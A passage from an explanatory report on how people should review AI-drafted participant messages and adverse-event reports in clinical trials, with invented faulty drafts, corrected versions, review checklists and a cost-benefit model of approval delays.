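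> Dear participant, we have paused the 10 mg dose in your arthritis study as a precaution. If you take 10 mg, please stop your study tablets today. If you take 20 mg, carry on as normal. You do not need to do anything else. If you have any questions, reply to this message.

The message is clear, polite and wrong in three ways.

**The draft names the wrong group.** The model has swapped the two doses, so 60 people would stop a dose that the sponsor considers safe, and another 60 would keep taking the one it has just paused. A program that compares drug names in the draft and the original note would not catch the error, and a check on numbers might also miss it, because "10 mg" and "20 mg" both appear in the note.

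**The draft does not tell anyone to taper.** Stopping a steroid in a day after two months of taking it can make a person seriously ill. The draft would have this fault even if the model had named the right group, and the fault is harder to find than the wrong group because the sponsor's note does not mention tapering. The tapering schedule is in the protocol, which nobody gave to the model. A reviewer who compares the draft with the note will find nothing missing, so she has to know how people come off steroids or look it up.

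**Nobody can answer the participant.** The texts tell participants to reply but come from a number that does not accept replies. A woman who stops her tablets on Friday and feels faint on Sunday may reply and wait for an answer that never comes. Reviewers cannot detect this fault from the wording, and the quickest way to find it is to reply to a test message.

Before correcting the text, a trial doctor has to decide how people should reduce the dose. Suppose that she wants everyone on 20 mg, which is four tablets a day, to take three until she can see them and plan the rest. The site then sends this only to the 60 people on 20 mg:

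> This message is from your study clinic. Please read it today. Our records show that you take four study tablets (20 mg) a day. Do NOT stop them suddenly, as this could make you seriously ill. From tomorrow, take three tablets each morning until you see the study doctor. We will phone you this weekend to arrange a visit. We are pausing the 20 mg dose because two people taking it had serious infections. Keep taking your other medicines as usual. If you have a fever, feel faint or keep vomiting, call the study doctor now on [24-hour number]. If nobody answers, go to an emergency department and tell them that you take steroids. Please reply YES when you have read this. If your tablets do not match this message, call us before changing anything.

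The last sentence protects against an error that no proofreader could catch, such as an out-of-date dose in the site's list. The request for a reply lets staff phone only the people who haven't answered. If 45 of the 60 have replied by Friday evening, staff have a much better chance of reaching the other 15 before the next morning's dose than if they had to call everyone.

The corrected text is longer, and a hurried reader might not finish it, so the warning against stopping suddenly is near the top, before the reason for the pause. The site should also tell the people on 10 mg, preferably on the same day, that their dose has not changed. Some of them will know someone in the other group and may otherwise decide on their own to stop.

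## Which messages need approval before sending, and what to check

A doctor can read the corrected text about the 20 mg steroid dose in about a minute, before any of the 60 people who need it takes another tablet. A participant who reports suicidal thoughts at two in the morning can't wait for a doctor to wake up and read a draft, so someone has to review the reply weeks in advance.

### Approve each message, approve the wording, or sample later

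Having a person approve each message before it is sent is the only arrangement that can stop an error in a particular message from reaching anyone. It works only if the approver is available in time and notices the error. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, physicians missed about two thirds of the errors.

A sponsor can instead have people approve fixed wording once, before the trial starts. This gives them time to discuss the four or five sentences and have a translator and a few patients read them too. The message can then go out at any hour without a reviewer on duty. Errors can still occur in the trigger, the phone number and any blanks that software fills in.

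The loosest arrangement is to let software send messages immediately and have staff check a sample later. The sponsor can use the sample to estimate how well the tool is working, but this does little for the people who got faulty messages. Suppose a tool sends 200 messages a week, 2% of them are seriously wrong, and staff read one in ten. Four faulty messages go out each week, and the sample contains 0.4 of them on average. If staff miss 70% of the errors they read, they will find one about every eight weeks, after about 33 faulty messages have gone out.

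CIOMS mentions an intermediate approach, in which an AI system passes the cases it handles poorly to a specialist. This would save a lot of reading if the system could identify those cases. In the GSK study by Hakim and colleagues, however, the model's uncertainty did not indicate which drafts were inaccurate, so a sponsor would have to test the approach before relying on it.

### The arrangement for each type of message

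Most of the table is inference, because no US or EU reporting rule expressly requires a person to approve an AI draft. The labels "law" and "guidance" mark points taken from an official text, and "inference" marks a judgement drawn from the evidence.

| Message | Approver | Timing | Fallback | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expedited report | A safety physician approves each report (inference) | Within the 7-day or 15-day limit (law), with the first reading at least two days earlier (inference) | Staff write it by hand (inference), or file an incomplete report on time and complete it later (EU law) | One wrong word can hide a SUSAR (inference); trial cases are a high-risk context (guidance) |
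| Warning to investigators | A sponsor's physician approves each warning (inference) | Within 15 days (US law); the same day if sites need to act (inference) | Staff phone the sites (inference) | Every site may change its care (inference); the warning must not reveal who took what (EU law) |
| Suicide-risk alert to staff | The investigator approves the trigger and the fixed wording once (inference) | Immediately (inference) | Software alerts another clinician if nobody responds (inference) | The alert exists to fetch a person, so it can't wait for one (inference) |
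| Message to a participant at risk | The investigator and ethics committee approve fixed wording once; a clinician approves anything written for her alone (inference) | Fixed message immediately, then a call from a clinician (inference) | Crisis line and on-call clinician (inference) | Waiting may do more harm than plain wording (inference) |
| Pause or end of treatment | A trial doctor approves each text, or one text for a whole group (inference from the doctor's responsibility for care, which is EU law) | Before the next dose (inference) | Staff phone participants, starting with those whose next dose is soonest (inference) | A wrong instruction can injure someone within a day (inference) |
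| Appointment reminder | The site approves fixed wording once and checks a sample (inference) | On schedule (inference) | Staff phone anyone whose reminder did not arrive (inference) | Most errors are minor and easy to correct (inference) |

For reports, the inference has some support from drug safety specialists at FDA. They have argued that AI is useful for sorting reports and coding narratives, but that its output needs human oversight and quality assurance before it informs regulatory decisions, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies*. Oversight could mean less than reading every report, but a trial usually produces few SUSARs, each due within days, so a sponsor would gain little by reading only some of them.

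Whether a message needs approval depends more on its content than on its label. A reminder about Thursday's blood test might include the line "Do not take your study tablet until after the test." That is an instruction about treatment, so a doctor should approve it. A model that writes reminders freely could add such a line, which is a reason to use fixed wording even for messages that seem trivial.

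How quickly a person responds to a suicide-risk alert is the least settled part of the table. In *The effects of short video app–guided mindfulness meditation*, a licensed psychological consultant reviewed alerts, and people got a referral within 24 hours. In the second group that used the chatbot Sona, half of the counsellors' calls that Glasner and colleagues could time began within seven minutes. A trial can't promise a response that fast without paying people to be on duty, and a trial without such staff should not imply it in its fixed message.

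### When approval is worth the delay

Approval takes time, and a participant may come to harm while she waits. It is worth the delay when:

draft error rate × (1 − miss rate) × harm of an error > harm of waiting

The left side is the average harm that the reviewer prevents per message.

The figures that follow are invented. Suppose that 3% of the drafts for participants in distress contain a serious error, such as telling someone in danger that she need not call anyone. Reviewers miss 70% of these errors and so catch 30%. On an arbitrary scale, one such error does 100 units of harm:

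0.03 × 0.3 × 100 = 0.9

Approval is worthwhile if a clinician can approve the draft within ten minutes and the wait does 0.5 units of harm. If nobody can look at it for four hours and the wait does 12 units of harm, requiring approval does about 13 times as much harm as it prevents.

Both waiting figures come to a loss of 0.05 units a minute, so a wait of 18 minutes cancels out what approval saves. If approving a draft took as long as starting a call did in the Sona study, the average wait of about 11 minutes would lose less than approval saves, and the longest wait, 58 minutes, would lose about three times what approval saves. A 63-hour wait over a weekend would lose 189 units.

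It may seem to follow that the software should send the draft unread whenever the wait is long. But the formula compares only two options, sending a generated draft with approval and sending it without. A fixed message is a third. Suppose that it goes wrong twice in a thousand times, perhaps because of an outdated phone number, and that its impersonal wording does one unit of harm on average:

| Option | Harm from errors | Other harm | Total |
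|---|---|---|---|
| Generated draft, sent unread | 0.03 × 100 = 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Generated draft, approved after ten minutes | 0.03 × 0.7 × 100 = 2.1 | 0.5 from waiting | 2.6 |
| Generated draft, approved after four hours | 0.03 × 0.7 × 100 = 2.1 | 12 from waiting | 14.1 |
| Fixed message, sent immediately | 0.002 × 100 = 0.2 | 1.0 from impersonal wording | 1.2 |

Sending the draft unread does far less harm than waiting four hours, but more than twice as much as sending the fixed message. On these figures, sending the draft unread would be the better choice only if the fixed message's impersonal wording did more than 2.8 units of harm.

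The four-hour case also needs an on-call clinician. The wait is so harmful because the participant needs to talk to a person, and a written message can't replace that. If the sponsor pays a clinician to be reachable at night, the clinician should spend the first ten minutes phoning the participant rather than approving a message.

The break-even point rises as reviewers catch more errors or as more drafts contain them. If reviewers missed only one error in eight, as in the speech recognition figures, approval would be worth a wait of about 52 minutes. If only 0.5% of drafts were faulty and reviewers still missed 70% of the errors, it would be worth a wait of three minutes. The formula leaves out the reviewer's time and assumes that reviewers catch the most harmful errors as often as the rest, which may be too optimistic.

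The harm from waiting rarely grows at a steady rate. A message telling a participant to stop taking a morning tablet can usually wait a few hours the evening before with almost no harm, but it is too late if it arrives after breakfast. Delaying an expedited report by a day, well inside the deadline, does little harm as long as the sponsor has already phoned the sites if other participants are in danger. Approving each report individually therefore makes sense even when the reviewers are mediocre.

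### Checks for an AI-drafted report

A reviewer should make these checks against the source documents, since a draft can be consistent with itself and still be wrong.

| Check | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|
| Identity | Matches the participant number, age and sex to the site's form, and looks for a duplicate of the case |
| Minimum elements | Finds the patient, reporter, suspect product and event in the records, not just in the draft |
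| Dates | Puts the first dose, last dose, first symptom and main tests in order |
| Dose | Confirms the amount, the unit, how often the participant took it and any changes |
| Seriousness | Applies the legal criteria to the records |
| Investigator's opinion on cause | Confirms that the draft gives it unaltered |
| Expectedness | Compares the diagnosis with the safety information in force when the reaction occurred |
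| Negations | Traces every "no", "not" and "negative" in both texts |
| Missing facts | Lists what a doctor would want to know, then looks for each item |

The identity check includes looking for duplicates, because one illness can be reported twice, perhaps once by the site and once by the hospital. *Does generative AI mean the “end of history” for pharmacovigilance automation?* lists this among reviewers' basic tasks, along with verifying completeness, setting priorities and combining information from several cases. A reviewer who reads one draft at a time can't combine information across cases, so someone also has to read the liver cases together.

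The dose check has to cover the information given to the model as well as its answer. *Artificial Intelligence*, a case report from perioperative medicine, describes a patient on a low dose of a blood thinner to prevent clots. The question put to the AI system didn't mention that the dose was preventive, so the system cited studies of patients on full treatment doses. The care team decided to continue as before, until consultants pointed out the discrepancy. Proofreading the answer would not have helped, because the error came from the missing information.

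It makes sense to list the missing facts before opening the draft, because gaps are harder to notice after reading a fluent account. For a liver injury, the list would include other medicines, alcohol, viral hepatitis, earlier liver tests, and what happened when the patient stopped the drug.

### A faulty narrative and its source record

Here is an invented record for the woman in the arthritis trial. ALT is an enzyme that leaks into the blood from damaged liver cells.

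| Document | Relevant entries |
|---|---|
| Site's dosing log | Participant 0417, woman, 58. First dose 2/3/2026. Two 10 mg tablets every morning. No entry after 10 April |
| Husband's phone call, 13 April | Yellow since Saturday 11 April, in hospital since Sunday |
| Investigator's report, 13 April | Jaundice, hospital admission. "Probably related to study drug" |
| Hospital's letter, received 4 May | Admitted 12 April with hepatic necrosis. ALT 2,140 U/L (normal up to 40). Hepatitis A and B negative. No history of heavy drinking. Home on 24 April, ALT 310 |
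| Family doctor's note, received 7 May | Paracetamol, 1 g four times a day since 20 February |
| Investigator's brochure in force in April | Lists raised liver enzymes but no other liver reaction |

The sponsor reported the case in April. In May a model drafts the follow-up:

> Participant 0417, a 58-year-old woman, began the study drug on 3 February 2026 at 10 mg daily. On 11 April she developed jaundice and went to hospital, where her ALT was 2,140 U/L (normal up to 40). She had a history of heavy drinking and took no other relevant medicines. Tests for viral hepatitis were negative. She stopped the study drug and recovered. The investigator could not rule out the study drug as a cause. The event is expected because the investigator's brochure lists raised liver enzymes.

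The identity and the minimum elements are right, so this would count as a valid report. The other checks find nine faults:

| Check | Draft | Records | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | First dose on 3 February | First dose on 2 March (the site writes the day first) | Lengthens the gap before her jaundice from 40 days to 67 |
| Dose | 10 mg daily | 20 mg daily | Links the injury to half the true dose |
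| Seriousness | Attended hospital | 12 days as an inpatient | Removes a legal criterion of seriousness |
| Investigator's opinion | "Could not be excluded" | "Probably related" | Weakens a doctor's opinion |
| Expectedness | Expected | Hepatic necrosis, which the brochure does not list | Makes the case look like one that needs no expedited report |
| Negations | History of heavy drinking | No such history | Supplies a false alternative cause |
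| Missing facts | No other relevant medicines | Paracetamol, 4 g a day | Hides a possible alternative cause |
| Missing facts | Viral hepatitis tests negative | Results for hepatitis A and B only | Rules out more than the hospital tested for |
| Missing facts | Stopped the drug and recovered | No record that she stopped; ALT still high when she went home | Invents evidence against the drug |

Few real drafts would contain all of these errors. The heavy drinking and the softened opinion make the drug look safer, while the hidden paracetamol and the invented recovery make it look worse. A reviewer who checks only for errors that favour the sponsor would miss the last two.

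Software that compares terms, like the check Hakim and colleagues built, should flag "paracetamol" and "hepatic necrosis" because they are in the records but not in the draft. It would not flag "history of heavy drinking" because the same words are in the hospital's letter. A rule for dates might accept 3 February if it read 2/3/2026 with the month first, as the model did.

A corrected version reads:

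> Participant 0417, a 58-year-old woman, started the study drug on 2 March 2026 at 20 mg every morning. She had taken paracetamol, 1 g four times a day, since 20 February. She became jaundiced on 11 April and was admitted to hospital on 12 April with hepatic necrosis. Her ALT was 2,140 U/L (normal up to 40). Tests for hepatitis A and B were negative, and the records contain no mention of tests for other hepatitis viruses. She had no history of heavy drinking. The dosing log has no entry after 10 April, and the records do not show whether she stopped the study drug. She went home on 24 April with an ALT of 310 U/L. The investigator's opinion is "Probably related to study drug". The brochure in force in April lists raised liver enzymes but not hepatic necrosis, so the sponsor considers the event unexpected.

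The report now has two sentences identifying what is missing from the records, so the sponsor knows what to ask next. The hospital may have tested for other viruses without mentioning it, and the husband probably knows whether she kept taking the tablets.

### Checks for a message to a participant

Before approving a message to a participant, the reviewer should be able to confirm that:

- it is going to the right person, in the right treatment group
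- it states what the clinician decided, and nothing she did not decide
- it gives one clear instruction, near the beginning
- it is in a language the participant reads well
- a stranger who sees the phone's locked screen learns nothing private
- it does not reveal a treatment that the participant or site staff should not know
- the contact it names will answer at the hour when she is likely to need help.

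It is not always obvious whom a reply should address, because relatives write messages too. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (Gleason, Kidu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for testing AI on patients' messages outside the live record system. The researchers ran it with GPT-4.1 on 6,941 messages from older adults. When a patient mentioned a husband or wife, the model's output sometimes wrongly identified the writer as a carer. In a trial, this error might lead to a reply that gives a participant care instructions written about her in the third person, or one that tells her husband something she had not agreed to share.

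Gleason and colleagues also saw long, generic replies that did not address the patient's concern. Sarah Preum, one of the Dartmouth researchers, similarly said in Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) that AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one". A tired reviewer may well approve such a reply because nothing in it is false. The reviewer could ask what the participant will do in the five minutes after reading it. If the answer isn't clear, the message needs rewriting.

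The clinician who made a decision is the best person to check that the message states it correctly. If she is unavailable, the reviewer needs her decision in her own words. If a nurse's note reads only "hold, recheck Friday", the model may guess what to hold, and a reviewer with the same note would also have to guess.

A reviewer who doesn't read Polish can't approve a message in Polish. Translating the fixed messages before the trial costs little, but a message written for one person on a Saturday night may need an interpreter on the phone. A second model could translate the draft back into English for the reviewer, but a smooth translation might hide awkward or ambiguous wording in the Polish.

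A message that tells a participant to expect contact from staff should include a time. One of the people Glasner and colleagues interviewed suggested telling users how long they might wait for a call. "A nurse will phone you between 9 and 11 tomorrow morning" lets a participant judge whether she needs help sooner. Staff might not be available to keep that promise, so the reviewer should check the rota before approving the message.

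### Making the review real

A checklist does little for a reviewer who approves drafts from habit. Several changes to how the review is done may help, though the evidence for most of them is indirect.

**Reviewers should see the source beside the draft.** The test program at Johns Hopkins shows the AI's output next to the patient's message, with names and other identifying details masked. Physicians and others who tried it wanted more information about the patient to judge the output, and the masking software sometimes removed the names of medicines. A safety reviewer should therefore see the original documents if privacy rules allow, not only the masked copy that the model received. Ghafouri's AI checkers were useless without the records and fairly good with them, which also suggests that reviewers need the source, but neither study measured how many more errors people catch when they have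 it.

**The reviewer could form a judgement before reading the draft.** She would read the records and enter her own view of seriousness, cause and expectedness, and the software would open the draft only afterwards. This could help because a wrong suggestion can strongly mislead people, even very experienced radiologists, as in the mammogram experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. But judging first is only partial protection. The physicians that Chanda and colleagues tested had already answered each question, and they still sometimes gave up a correct answer when the AI was wrong. A recorded first opinion at least lets the software point out the disagreement and prompt her for a reason.

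CIOMS suggests putting simulated errors into a training environment to counter automation bias. A sponsor can also use them to estimate how often its reviewers miss errors. If a reviewer misses 6 of 20 planted errors, her true miss rate could plausibly be from 12% to 54%. If she misses 18 of 60, the range narrows to about 19% to 43%. The planted errors should include omissions, lost negations and softened opinions, because a test using only easily spotted errors, such as misspelt drug names, would make reviewers look better than they are.

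Planting errors among real drafts would be a more realistic test, and seeing errors more often might keep reviewers alert. It is also riskier, because a missed error could reach a regulator in a false report. The software would have to block these drafts from being sent, even if a reviewer approved them. Messages to participants in danger should not be used for such tests, because reviewing a planted error could delay an urgent message. CIOMS notes that drug safety has little experience of testing people and AI systems as a team, so a sponsor that tried this would have little precedent to follow.

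**Reviewers need a manageable workload.** High workload, complex tasks and time pressure all make automation bias more likely, according to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*. Careful review also takes time. In *Generative AI–Assisted Progressive-Disclosure Case-Based Learning for Clinical Reasoning in Occupational Medicine*, a medical teaching study, three lecturers independently reviewed each AI-written case for students, and each review took 18.7 minutes. Every draft needed correction, with an average of 1.65 wrong medical values or thresholds and 2.43 logical inconsistencies.

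At that speed, a reviewer could handle about 19 drafts in six hours. Two hundred drafts would take 62 hours. A reviewer who had to release them all in a four-hour morning would have 72 seconds for each. The speed comes from teaching cases, and a safety narrative with several source documents could easily take longer. A sponsor can time its own staff on a few dozen drafts and use the results to set a daily limit.

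Drafting replies only when someone asks for one would also avoid producing drafts for messages that no one answers. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) studied 75 health professionals in New York whose system drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that got no response.

**Reviewers should have the power to reject drafts.** CIOMS wants drug safety staff to feel able to challenge a system's output, while accepting that a surprising output may be right. A "reject" button isn't enough if the reviewer must then write a long replacement herself the same day. Someone needs time set aside to write it, and managers should not count rejected drafts against the reviewer's productivity.

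Each review should leave a record of the draft, the final text, the approver's name, the time, and the version of the model and its instructions. The number of edits is a poor measure of how carefully someone checked, so sorting the corrections by type each month is more useful. If reviewers keep adding medicines that the drafts left out, the developer can change the model's instructions or the documents it receives. After any such change, the sponsor can rerun a fixed set of old cases with known answers, a check that CIOMS gives as an example.

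A trial's plan for outages has to cover absent people as well as broken software. In the veterans' trial that Brenner and colleagues describe, one clinician was responsible for each business day's alerts, so everyone knew whose job it was. The protocol by Yang and colleagues requires each university to have a written pathway before it starts, naming the clinical staff, the psychiatric service or emergency department, and the arrangements for out-of-hours cases. Glasner and colleagues recorded no failed deliveries among 365 alerts, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.8%. A trial should keep participants' phone numbers somewhere staff can reach when the main database is down, and staff should practise writing a narrative and calling a list of participants without the tool.

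### The objection that review becomes a formality

A sceptic could accept all these measures and still expect them to become less effective over time. Staff get used to a tool that is nearly always right and approve its drafts a little faster each month, until the sponsor has a signature on every report but no real check. The signatures may even make things worse by reassuring managers and making reviewers answerable for errors they had little chance of finding.

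There is good evidence for this worry from computer-read heart tracings, a much older technology. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients got unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The clinicians could see the heart tracing and had the authority to overrule the computer. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* concludes that automation bias can be reduced but not reliably removed.

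The measures also reduce the main attraction of AI drafts, which is that they save work. In Biro's simulation, 80% of the physicians agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload, according to Epocrates. Reading the source first and forming an independent opinion restores much of that work, so staff and managers will both be tempted to skip these steps. Some of the saving may remain, since the company in the GPT-4 pilot estimated that it saved time even with people checking every item. However, those people were checking database fields, which is easier than checking a narrative.

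The sceptic is right about any review that catches nothing. With a miss rate of 100%, the left side of the formula is zero, so even a one-minute delay isn't worth it. A sponsor can check whether a team has reached that point by planting errors and measuring how many its reviewers miss. If they missed 40% in January and 80% in December, the sponsor would have clear grounds for cutting their workload, rotating staff or having some narratives written by hand again.

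If nobody can review a type of AI draft properly, it is better to stop generating it, and to use fixed wording for participant messages and human writers for reports. Keeping the tool but dropping the reviewers would leave the drafts just as faulty, and the few errors that reviewers still catch would be sent too.
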